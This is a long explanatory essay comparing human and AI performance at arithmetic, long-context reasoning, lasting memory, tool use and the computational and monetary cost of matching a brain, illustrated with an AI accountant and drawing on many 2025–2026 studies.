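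The researchers gave 512,000-token versions of these tasks to leading mid-2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The models were nearly perfect at finding facts in texts of that length. On the tasks with cups, coins and a simulated stock market, they often did no better than a simple guessing strategy, and sometimes worse. Yen and colleagues point out that a person could solve all these tasks perfectly with enough time.

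The comparison with people is not quite fair, though. A person would need paper to follow dozens of tables, and Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code and gave those that reason in writing about 16,000 extra tokens for it, too few to write out every step of a 512,000-token game. One smaller model, Qwen 3.5 30B, was still listing swaps when it ran out of tokens. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens for some models didn't help, but that was still at most half the length of the texts in that experiment. Since written steps improved arithmetic so much, models might do considerably better with room to record every change.

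Models also confuse old information with new. If a supplier changes its bank details four times and all five versions are in the model's context window, the model may give an old account number instead of the current one. In people, psychologists call this proactive interference, where something learned earlier gets in the way of something learned later. *Unable to Forget* (2025) treats it as a limit on a model's working memory that is separate from the length of the context window.

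*When Context Changes* (2026) explains these mistakes as competition between the old and new versions, both of which the model has retained. It compares this to human memory, where something can be stored but temporarily out of reach, although the model still has both versions in its context. In people, new material can also interfere with old. According to *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), this is usually the stronger effect when people have just learned pairs of items, whereas models tend to retain what came first.

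Models are therefore far better than people at repeating exactly what a long text contains, and they read it much faster. Models without tools are probably still worse than a patient person with a pencil at working out how things stand after a long series of changes, though they may well be better than someone without a pencil.

### New memories after training

A model doesn't learn from its conversations, because using it leaves its parameters unchanged. To change them, a developer has to train the model, using software that compares its output with the desired output, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Doing this for every conversation would be expensive. It could also seriously breach confidentiality, because many customers normally share one set of parameters and the model might repeat one client's figures to another.

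Software can keep a long session going by summarizing the earlier part when the context window fills up. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details, such as why an attempt to fix a program failed. The summary is also more text, so it does not give the model a lasting memory.

Retraining can produce lasting memories, but it may destroy old ones. The same parameters help store many facts and skills, so adjusting them for one can spoil others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to add three-digit numbers, then reverse digits, then sort them, and finally do a different kind of addition. As the network learned each new task, it lost its ability to do the earlier ones.

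They prevented this by making the network rehearse. Before each new task, they kept a copy of the network and had it generate examples of the tasks it already knew. They then trained on the old and new examples together, minimizing

L = L_new + λ L_replay.

The first term measures errors on the new task, the second measures how far the network has drifted from its earlier behaviour, and λ sets how much that drift matters. The network then learned all four tasks without forgetting any. When Marek and colleagues also used the method to teach a Llama model with a billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware, the model lost almost no accuracy on tests of science and general knowledge.

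Rehearsal can't create space in a network that is already full. Marek and colleagues trained two versions of a network with 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. The first could improve its Spanish without losing any English, but the second was close to its capacity and had to lose some of one language to improve the other. Larger networks forgot less, so a very large model may have plenty of room for information about new clients, while a small, cheap one that has trained for a long time may not.

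*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites work on other approaches, including editing individual facts, restricting changes to directions that don't affect old knowledge, and building networks that keep memorizing while in use. Researchers often describe the problem as a conflict between stability, which protects old knowledge, and plasticity, which allows new learning. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) still diagnoses methods in these terms. Marek and colleagues argue that the two need not conflict if the network has spare capacity and rehearses what it knows.

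Even if rehearsal prevents forgetting, models still learn individual facts slowly. The people in Brady and colleagues' experiment saw each of 2,500 pictures once and could later recognize most of them. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 100 exposures to each fact to store even 1 bit per parameter. A model with spare capacity might need fewer. A developer can provide the repetition by having software rewrite an invoice in a hundred ways, but this takes time and computation for every document. Marek and colleagues used about 200,000 examples to teach Verilog, an approach that is reasonable for a programming language but impractical for remembering one conversation with a client.

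Current models are therefore worse than people at forming lasting memories from ordinary experience. An accountant who has worked with a client for ten years remembers a good deal about them without trying, while a model starts every conversation with the same parameters it had at release. This matters less if the client's records have been kept and fit into the context window, because the model can then reread all ten years of them in less time than the accountant needs to find the file.

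## Whether a calculator or database helps a machine more than a person

An AI accountant can send numbers to a calculator program and look up ten years of invoices in a database, instead of multiplying in its own network or keeping the invoices in its context window. Several commenters on *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math* thought this settled the question, and one called connecting a neural network to an ordinary computer a "no-brainer". If they are right, it hardly matters how well the machine calculates or remembers unaided.

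Another commenter replied that people can use calculators and chess programs too, so an AI has no natural advantage there. The fair comparison is then between a machine and a person with the same tools. The commenter allowed that a machine might have a better connection to its tools, but thought this would amount to little more than faster typing or mouse movement. Someone else pointed out that a person using a calculator faces a longer delay than a digital mind would. The answer therefore depends on how fast and reliable the link between mind and tool is.

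### What tools add

Language models have used tools for several years. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces the practice to 2023 work such as program-aided language models, which write a program and have a computer do the calculation, and Toolformer, which learned when to call a tool.

*BeyondBench* (2025) tested nine models with and without tools. Accuracy at multiplication rose from 82.4 per cent unaided to 98.2 per cent with a calculator. Web search made almost no difference. A code interpreter helped more than a calculator with tasks that take many repeated steps, such as finding prime numbers.

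Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested models on 300 problems that included division, logarithms and powers. Six of the models averaged about 86 per cent without tools and 99.8 per cent with a code interpreter that worked properly.

Tools add less when calculation is only part of the task. *SciDA* (2025) reports that a code interpreter raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 30.2 to 40.2 on scientific calculation problems, which still required the model to choose the right formula. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page about the 2,500-question test of that name, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 per cent without tools and 64.7 per cent with web search and code.

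The gain is much larger when the task is to find something. According to *Section 6*, a companion page, the same model scored 86.9 per cent on a web-research test with tools and 24.0 per cent without them. The model also did no written reasoning in the run without tools, so tools may not account for the whole difference.

A calculator no longer makes the strongest models of late 2026 much more accurate at a single multiplication, since they can already multiply 20-digit numbers without one. It mainly saves tokens. A calculation that takes thousands of tokens of written reasoning takes a few dozen as a request to a program.

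### Where a tool call can go wrong

A mind has to notice that it needs a calculator before it can use one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested this with four small open models and 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a problem as needing the calculator if the model got it wrong at least once in ten unaided attempts. They then offered the calculator and recorded whether the model called it.

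The models made the wrong choice about whether to call the calculator on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of problems. Qwen3-8B mostly called the calculator for problems it could do alone. Llama 3.2 3B called it for only about a quarter of the problems where it needed help. Simple programs trained on the models' hidden states could often detect that a problem was too hard, and most mistakes arose because the model did not act on this information by calling the calculator.

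Larger models also misjudge when to use tools. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when none of the available tools was relevant, leading models still called one about 20 per cent of the time. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that telling models to use tools less also suppressed necessary calls.

Anyone would use a calculator to multiply two ten-digit numbers, but hardly anyone would use one for 7 × 8, even though players of the phone arithmetic game got it wrong about 13 per cent of the time.

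The next step is to write the request, and a person may press the wrong key. If someone mistypes one digit in 200, the chance of entering two ten-digit numbers correctly is 0.995²⁰, or about 90 per cent. A model is unlikely to make that mistake, but it can get the form or content of the request wrong. The two small models in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) chose the right tool but often left out part of a search phrase. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent when it reasoned first, because it described the call it planned to make but never made a valid one. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found that models sometimes used the wrong tool names, and that most models were more likely to fail the whole task when they made faulty calls.

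A calculator multiplies as quickly and exactly for a person as for a model, which is why the commenter thought neither had an advantage.

The user then has to read the result and use it sensibly. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked models to square numbers of up to 40 digits. GPT-OSS-120B called the calculator almost every time and got 99 per cent right. Llama 3.2 3B called it for all 1,000 problems but got every one wrong. On school word problems with large numbers, forcing Llama to use the calculator corrected 10 wrong answers but made 219 correct answers wrong.

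Mohsenvand proved a simple limit on what exact calculation can guarantee. When an answer depends on a chain of calculations,

P(wrong answer) ≤ P(a calculation is wrong) + P(wrong numbers go in) + P(the results are combined wrongly).

A perfect calculator reduces the first term to zero but doesn't change the other two. If the AI accountant enters last year's tax rate, the arithmetic will be correct but the tax figure will still be wrong.

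A careful user might notice that such an answer looks odd. Yang and colleagues tested this in language models by secretly altering the numbers that a code interpreter returned. They changed each number by 1 to 100 per cent and reversed the sign in half the cases. Across 14 models, 35.5 per cent of the false results ended up in the final answer. The rate was nearly as high, 33.5 per cent, on problems that the models got right without a tool.

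The models often had enough information to do better. When two Qwen reasoning models gave the false answer, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict about nine times out of ten. Six models adopted a wrong output 40.2 per cent of the time when it came from their own tool call, but only 1.8 per cent of the time when the same output came from the user. Instructing the models to verify conflicting results lowered the 40.2 per cent rate to 30.4 per cent without making them less accurate when the tool was right.

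Real code interpreters don't falsify their output, so it usually makes sense to trust them, and people trust calculators for the same reason. The experiment is more relevant to mistakes in the program or its inputs, which produce results that look as official as correct ones.

### One multiplication, then a thousand

The difference in delay is easy to estimate for a single calculation. Suppose the accountant needs the product of the two ten-digit numbers, which together contain about 66 bits, as does the 20-digit answer. Suppose also that a person passes on 10 bits a second, the general rate estimated for human behaviour, and that a model writes 100 tokens a second and calls the calculator without reasoning first.

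| Step | Model with a code interpreter | Person at a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the need | No separate delay | 1 second |
| Writing the request | 40 tokens: 0.4 seconds | 66 bits: 6.6 seconds |
| Running the program | 0.5 seconds, nearly all of it overhead | 0.5 seconds |
| Reading the result and writing it down | 7 tokens: 0.07 seconds | 66 bits: 6.6 seconds |
| Total | About 1 second | About 15 seconds |

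A person and a human-level AI should both get the right answer if they choose a suitable program, and a client on the phone would be happy with either. A spreadsheet that keeps only 15 significant digits would round a longer answer for both.

Now suppose the accountant has to do a calculation for each of 1,000 expenses, using each result to decide how to treat the next expense. The amounts are shorter than ten digits, so a person might need only 5 seconds with the calculator each time, or about an hour and 23 minutes in total. At 1 second a call, the model would take about 17 minutes.

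But the judgements take time too. If a person thinks for a minute about each expense, the whole job takes 65,000 seconds, or about 18 hours, and an instant calculator would save less than 8 per cent of that. If the model needs 5 seconds for each judgement, it finishes in 100 minutes, and an instant calculator would save a sixth of that time.

The delay matters more the faster a mind thinks. An emulation running 10,000 times faster than a person would finish all 1,000 one-minute judgements in 6 seconds, but spend another 17 minutes waiting for its calculator. A built-in calculator would help that emulation enormously, but would be only a small convenience for a mind that thinks at human speed.

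Some current models are also slow to start responding. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites measurements in which Claude Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to produce its first token. If it paused that long before each of 1,000 calls, the pauses alone would total nearly three days.

In practice, a long job is unlikely to need so much reasoning before every call. *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research* describes a project in which an earlier version, Fable 5, made about 2,000 tool calls in nearly 15 hours, by its own count, or one every 27 seconds on average, even with more than 80 copies sharing the work. It used nearly half the tokens for checking.

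A person who can program can avoid much of the delay. The accountant could record each judgement in a spreadsheet column and apply one formula to all 1,000 rows. The formula could also keep a running total, such as how much of an allowance the client has left. Code helps models in the same way. *E-Bench* (2026) found that letting models run code sharply reduced the number of separate tool calls in the most tool-intensive tasks, and that one block of code could replace a long series of calls without loss of accuracy.

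This works only if someone can write down the rule in advance. If each result changes a judgement that only the accountant can make, the accountant has to go back to the calculator 1,000 times. The accountant could write a program that sends those judgements to a language model, but then the AI would be doing most of the accountant's job.

Errors also add up. If a tool user gets each calculation right 99.8 per cent of the time, like the six models with a working code interpreter, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 1,000 right is

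0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14, or about 14 per cent.

A person who mistyped one amount in 500 would have the same odds. Both would need a way to catch mistakes, such as comparing the total with the client's bank statement.

A direct trial would give accountants and models the same files and the same spreadsheet. Comparisons on equal terms are easier to find for games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions a model and people take in puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. Counting actions keeps typing speed out of the comparison, but these games don't show how well people or models would use a calculator.

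### Looking things up in a store of records

A database can make up for a poor memory much as a calculator makes up for poor arithmetic. The system saves records outside the model, and a search program copies the relevant ones into the context window when the model sends a query. The stored text doesn't fade, and the model doesn't need retraining to use it. Filing cabinets have long given people the same help.

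If the accountant knows the invoice number, looking up the invoice is as mechanical as multiplying. Searching by description works less well, as it does in the context window, because the description may not match the words in the record and the search may return a similar but wrong one.

Tests of web search give some idea of how often this fails. Wu and colleagues asked six open models 314 questions, each about a single fact. The models got between 17 and 44 per cent right without search, and between 62 and 76 per cent right when they had to search. Yang and colleagues tested six models, which answered 94.2 per cent of questions correctly when the search results contained the right information. The two studies used different questions and models, but the gap suggests that finding the right record is harder than reading it.

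Searching can also make a good answer worse. Wu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 people and things that had come up in real chats. Its description was accurate without search in 150 cases, and searching made 48 of these less accurate. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it always searched. Choosing the better of the two answers each time would have scored 0.94, but that requires knowing in advance when a search will help.

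Out-of-date records are a particular danger. Yang and colleagues replaced correct facts in search results with ones that had once been true or were easy to confuse with the truth, such as the name of a former German chancellor. The 14 models they tested repeated 68.0 per cent of these false facts. Stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, repeated about half. An AI accountant could make the same mistake by using a supplier's old bank details.

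A client's own files should be easier to search than the web, and a database would mark the old bank details as replaced if somebody kept it up to date.

Exact storage may help people more than models, because people often remember that there is something to look up. An accountant who took an angry phone call in the spring remembers that it happened, roughly when, and perhaps which supplier it was about. That is often enough to find the invoice, even if the accountant has forgotten its number. A model that starts each conversation afresh doesn't have these clues unless a summary in its context window mentions the call.

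### Could people have the same link?

One commenter on the forum post noted that people are harder to connect to software than an AI is, because nobody can directly read from and write to human neurons. A brain-computer interface, which exchanges signals directly with the brain, might remove this difference.

A brain implant would probably not let a person enter a calculation much faster. If the limit of about 10 bits a second is in the brain rather than the fingers, getting two ten-digit numbers out of someone's head would take as long with an implant as with typing.

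Sending the answer back into the brain could be more useful, but only if the device delivered it in a form the brain could use. Even a language model with a built-in calculator needed trained connections to and from the calculator, although its designers could read and adjust every value in the network, which surgeons cannot do with a brain.

An easier way to shorten the link between a tool and its user is to move results directly between tools. A person can copy and paste a 20-digit number from one window to another without reading it, and a program can pass a result from one calculation to the next without showing it to the model. The person or model then only has to decide what to do with the number, and conveying that decision takes far fewer bits than conveying the number itself.

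### Whether the skill belongs to the AI

If a machine multiplies perfectly by calling a calculator, it is not obvious whether the machine is good at multiplication or only at using calculators. The answer can decide how it compares with people, since a machine with a calculator will easily beat a person without one.

Testers disagree about whether to count a model's tools as part of the system being tested. ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzle games, counts only the language model's own performance in its official scores, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Some systems may have done better with extra software around the model, but ARC Prize argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help with new tasks. Google DeepMind's researchers prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools.

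Allowing outside tools and forbidding them are both defensible, as long as the same rule applies to people and machines. It is misleading to compare a machine that has a calculator with a person who isn't allowed one. When neither has outside tools but both can write out their working, the strongest models are far more accurate than people at long multiplication. When both have a calculator, they are about equally accurate and the model is faster.

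A machine's tools can still be seen as more fully its own than a person's. A developer can train a model together with its calculator and supply both with every copy, so the model always has it, while a person can forget a calculator at home or never learn to use a spreadsheet. A client choosing between an AI and a human accountant cares about which tools each will actually use on the job.

Mohsenvand's small arithmetic model shows how hard it can be to separate a machine's own ability from the help its tools give. The model works on an image of a sheet of squared paper, three cells at a time. An ordinary program stores the sheet, moves the view and writes down the model's output, but the model computes every digit of the result. With this help it got all 220 problems in Mohsenvand's comparison right. Without the sheet it would lose its place at once. A child doing long multiplication relies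 on an exercise book in much the same way, and the teacher still marks the answer as the child's own work.

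## Whether a machine as costly as a brain has anything to spare

If a machine must cost no more to run than a person costs to employ, matching human thinking might use up the whole budget. The machine might then be no better than people at arithmetic or exact recall.

### The argument from cost

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Matching a person's general intelligence requires about as much computation as the brain performs.
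2. A machine that costs no more than a person can afford only about that much computation.
3. Being much better than people at arithmetic and exact recall would require a substantial amount more.
4. Therefore, a machine at human cost would not be much better than people at arithmetic or exact recall.

The conclusion that a human-level AI would be no better than people at arithmetic and memory depends on a premise that is easy to overlook, which is that these extra abilities would need a lot of resources. If they need very little, a machine that uses nearly all its resources to match a brain could still have them.

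Logos01 came close to this argument in the 2011 discussion under lukeprog's post, saying that a machine would quite likely have to replicate all of a person's computation, but did not expect the machine to be on a tight budget. Logos01 estimated that only about 1 per cent of an American's pay goes towards feeding the brain and that a machine could work about four times as many hours, so the running costs of 400 machines might equal one person's pay. But faul_sname thought brain-scale computing would be expensive. The lowest estimate faul_sname had seen for the brain was 38 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and hardware that fast would have cost nearly $70 million at the time.

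In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that cost will limit attempts to emulate human thought in other materials. In theory, any general-purpose computer can run any program, but only with unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. Kelly therefore expects that only something very like living brain tissue could think in a very human way at a useful speed. Growing such tissue would be so expensive that it would make more sense to produce a human.

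Kelly expects silicon minds to be very unlike human ones, and he does not conclude that machines will be bad at arithmetic. He points out that a calculator is already "a genius in math". His argument is about the resources needed to copy human thought, so it supports the first premise only if a machine has to copy human thought to match human intelligence.

### How much computation it takes to match a brain

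Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough.

One method counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives

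(10¹³ to 10¹⁵) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The middle of this range, in powers of ten, is 10¹⁵. Carlsmith thinks this is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose work artificial systems can already approximate, such as the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does.

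A third method uses physics to set an upper limit on how many operations the brain can perform. Landauer's principle (named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, not the psychologist who estimated human memory) gives the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 10 watts could erase at most about 3 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform no more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

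Carlsmith discusses the remaining method, which measures communication, only briefly. AI Impacts worked it out in more detail in *Brain performance in TEPS*. TEPS stands for "traversed edges per second", a measure of how fast a computer can follow the links in a large random network. In the brain, the links are synapses, so AI Impacts multiplied their number by how often they carry a signal:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals a second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

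The best supercomputer of November 2014 reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴, just inside this range. AI Impacts measured communication because large computers often use more resources to move information than to calculate with it, and the brain may do the same. The estimate leaves out communication inside neurons and assumes that following one link in a computer is equivalent to sending one signal across a synapse.

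These estimates suggest how much computation would be enough, but the argument about spare capacity depends on how much is necessary. Carlsmith warns that none of the four methods directly shows the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's way.

### Copying the brain or doing its work another way

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) illustrates the difference with two ways to multiply numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Both give the same answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude.

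One real example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, ordinary 25-megahertz computers could imitate it imperfectly but well enough to play its games. Reproducing the console exactly took so much more computation that in 2011 it strained a computer running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the console's speed.

A machine might need to be an exact copy to behave exactly like a particular accountant, but it would not need to be one just to do the accountant's job. The 2023 post therefore cuts the estimate for the brain by a factor of about 100, though it says it does not justify that number. It gives a 75 per cent chance that a single high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed, once people had found the right software and spent a few years improving it.

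Playing chess much better than a human takes a "brain" far smaller than an insect's, according to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom the post quotes. By the post's figures, a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can do it, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better.

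Language models also seem to use less computation than the brain. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to write 100 tokens a second, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ for the brain. The first premise could still be true, because current models lack some human abilities, such as forming lasting memories from ordinary experience. But a machine can evidently do a great deal of human mental work with far fewer operations than Carlsmith's estimate.

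### Is the brain's way also the cheapest?

Jacob Cannell gives the best reason to think that a low-power machine would have to work like a brain. In the forum post *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is close to the limits of what a physical computer can do with 10 watts.

Cannell treats each synapse as a small multiplier that uses continuously varying signals instead of digits. To match the precision of an 8-bit digital multiplier, a synapse has to move about 100,000 charged particles per operation, because fewer would leave too much random noise. From this, Cannell calculates that the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and that sending signals along its wiring needs about the same again. The 10 watts that the brain uses would then be within roughly ten times the minimum. Running it a thousand times faster would take about 10 kilowatts, so Cannell thinks that even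 its slowness saves energy. If this is right, an energy-efficient AI will have to resemble a brain.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that these limits come from current engineering, not physics. Physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Multiplication also doesn't have to use continuously varying signals. The paper calculates that the physical minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is nearly 19,000 times lower than Cannell's figure.

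Cannell answered that the claim applied only to conventional computers, which lose energy every time they erase a bit or send one down a wire, and agreed to state this more carefully. Computers that avoid these losses may never be practical. Cannell's version of the limit is more relevant for a machine built in the next few years.

Even so, Cannell's case does not imply that a machine would be bad at arithmetic, because it concerns tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. Cannell concedes in a footnote that for newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers, the evidence that the brain is inefficient is "quite strong".

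The brain is inefficient at arithmetic, by Cannell's own figures. One 8-bit multiplication should take about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so the 25 one-digit products in a five-digit multiplication should take about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. A brain that spends five minutes on the problem uses 3,000 joules, about a hundred quadrillion times as much, though most of this energy goes to other things. A machine with components as efficient as the brain's could connect a few of them to form an ordinary multiplier.

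### What a person's pay would buy

The second premise rests on confusing the cost of running a brain with the cost of employing a person. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 10-watt brain on electricity would cost 0.15 cents an hour. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) cites an official average American wage of $33.54 an hour in May 2025. *AlphaEval* (2026) multiplies American wages by 1.3 to allow for benefits such as healthcare and pensions, which brings the total to about $43.60 an hour, or about 29,000 times the cost of the brain's electricity.

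Hardware costs more than electricity. In 2020, Carlsmith priced a chip that could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at around $10,000. Ten of them, running continuously for three years, would provide 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for less than $4 an hour before electricity. That figure excludes the memory and connections the system would need. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, enough of these chips would cost about $380 an hour, far more than most people earn.

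Cannell estimated that a 2021 graphics chip (GPU) could do roughly as much computing as a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the brain's memory. About a thousand GPUs together could hold a brain-sized network and run a thousand copies of it at once, so each copy would need the equivalent of one GPU. *InferenceBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, puts the cost of GPU time at $47.76 for 24 hours, or $1.99 an hour. If that price is for a single GPU at least as powerful as those of 2021, employing one worker for an hour costs as much as renting about 22 GPUs for an hour.

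Communication within the machine might be the more expensive part. AI Impacts calculated that matching the brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer moves information internally, would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour at 2014 prices. It expected the price to fall tenfold every four years, which would bring it to between $4.70 and $170 an hour in 2026. That range includes the hourly cost of most workers.

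On the central estimates, a machine that costs as much as a human could perform several times as much computation as a brain does. It would have little to spare only if the true requirement were near the top of the estimated ranges.

The price of AI work has changed quickly. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model reached human-level performance on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, with a score of 87.5 per cent. It made 1,024 separate attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle. That cost around $3,000 a puzzle, while a person could solve one for about $5.

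By mid-2026, many models could compete with skilled workers on price. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave models long AI research and development tasks and calculated what each attempt cost at public prices. An American software developer earns $71.20 an hour on average, or about $92.60 with benefits. The last column shows how much of a developer's time the cost of an attempt would buy.

| Model | Average cost per attempt | Developer's time for the same money |
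|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $89.90 | 58 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 | $33.00 | 21 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | $16.50 | 11 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $4.30 | 2.8 minutes |
| LongCat-2.0 | $3.90 | 2.5 minutes |

Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.790, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.772. These scores count the best of three attempts, so getting 0.790 from Opus 4.7 would cost about $270 a task, as much as nearly three hours of a developer's time. Any of these models would still be much cheaper than a developer for a task that would take the developer a whole day, provided the model could do it well enough.

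An hour of a model's work can nevertheless cost as much as an hour of a person's. In *InferenceBench*, twelve two-hour runs cost between about $70 and $1,650 in fees, depending on the model, or roughly $3 to $69 an hour. Opus 4.7 was again the most expensive. A developer who wanted to charge an average worker's wage for its work would have to cut the cost of running it.

Fees are often not the largest expense. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* estimates that if users do nothing else while an agent works, their waiting time accounts for 58 to 98 per cent of the combined cost. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that ran on a small device using tens of watts. Each solved task took a few tens of kilojoules, roughly the energy a brain uses in an hour. Electricity was the smallest cost, and the largest was human labour, such as writing a program to check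 the agent's answers for each new kind of task.

### What the extra abilities would cost

Suppose, against this evidence, that thinking really does take up the machine's entire budget of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The designer now wants to add an ordinary processor that does a billion exact operations a second. Its share of the budget is

10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = one millionth.

The designer could make room for it by slowing the rest of the machine by a millionth. The machine would then fall about seven seconds behind over a working year of 2,000 hours.

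In return, it would gain far more arithmetic capacity than any accountant needs. Someone who did one calculation every five seconds throughout a forty-year career would do about 58 million, which the processor could do in less than a tenth of a second. Even if the machine had only 10¹³ FLOP/s in total, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for what thinking requires, the processor would use just a ten-thousandth of it.

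Exact storage is also cheap. A trillion bits is a thousand times what Landauer, the psychologist, estimated that a person retains over a lifetime. It takes up

10¹² bits ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 125 gigabytes,

which fits easily on an ordinary laptop's disk. The machine would also have to search its records, but a program can find an invoice by number with very little computation if it keeps an index.

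Limited computing power is a reason to add a calculator. A language model with 100 billion active parameters can use between 10¹⁵ and 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to work out a long multiplication in writing, which would take all the machine's computing power for one to six seconds. Writing a 40-token request to a calculator and copying a seven-token answer takes about 10¹³ FLOP, or a hundredth of a second at full power.

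A calculator would also save nearly all the money that written calculation costs in tokens and waiting time. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's price in September 2026 as $3.96 per million tokens written, so 5,000 to 30,000 tokens of calculation cost 2 to 12 cents. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, the user also waits between 50 seconds and five minutes, which costs between 47 cents and $2.80 at the average American wage.

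Similarly, the study of power electronics found that one of the two most effective ways to reduce the agent's running costs was to show it the simulated result of each design it proposed. Improving the agent's observations came before using a larger model or more reasoning. The simulator did the exact calculations that the agent would otherwise have had to guess or work out.

### When calculation has to be part of thinking

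A more serious version of the argument from cost is that a calculator helps only when the machine decides to use it, whereas some of an accountant's most useful arithmetic happens without any decision. An accountant reading through a client's expenses may notice that the fuel bill looks too high for the mileage. A machine with a perfect calculator but no feel for numbers might never check.

To be far better than people at this, the machine would have to calculate as it read. The arithmetic would still take very little computation. A page with 50 numbers contains 1,225 pairs, so finding the sum, difference, product and ratio of every pair takes 4,900 operations. A processor doing a billion a second would need about five millionths of a second. But nearly all the results would be meaningless. Most of the computation would go into recognizing that fuel divided by mileage matters, and that this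 client's figure is strange for someone who drives a small van. The machine needs its general intelligence for that, and can't use a simple circuit instead.

The same is true of memory. A record on a disk does nothing until somebody searches for it, but the accountant may read a new invoice and be reminded of an old one. Facts stored in a network's parameters can come up unprompted like this, but they take up much more space. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion bits would fill 500 billion parameters. At two bytes each, those parameters would take up 1,000 gigabytes, eight times the space the bits would take on disk, and they would have to be in much faster and more expensive memory.

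A machine could hold as much in its parameters as a person remembers and keep everything else on disk. The billion bits that a person retains over a lifetime would fill 500 million parameters, which is only 0.5% of a model with 100 billion. To be reminded of things far more reliably than a person is, the machine would need to use more of its parameters for memory.

Kelly thinks this kind of conflict affects all minds because designers "can only have tradeoffs", so a machine that does a bit of everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialized one. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to Kelly and to Erik Hoel. Hoel had compared mental abilities to sliders that mostly move in opposite directions, so that improving attention might harm memory. His evidence included savants, who have one extraordinary skill and serious difficulties elsewhere.

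The reply points out that people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Some savants also function well in general, which would be hard to explain if every exceptional skill had to weaken other abilities. Brains also devote much of their effort to things an artificial system does not need, and a designer can give these up first. The 2023 post on hardware guesses that leaving out functions such as smell would save about half of the brain's computation. Half of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is 500,000 times what the processor that performs a billion operations a second needs.

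An artificial system could also switch skills on and off, as Mohsenvand's model did with its additional arithmetic parameters. These made up about 1.2 per cent of the model's size, far more than a millionth. Integrating arithmetic clearly takes more resources than the calculation itself, but few designers would have to abandon a project over 1.2 per cent. A switch is less helpful for noticing odd figures, because that skill has to be on all the time.

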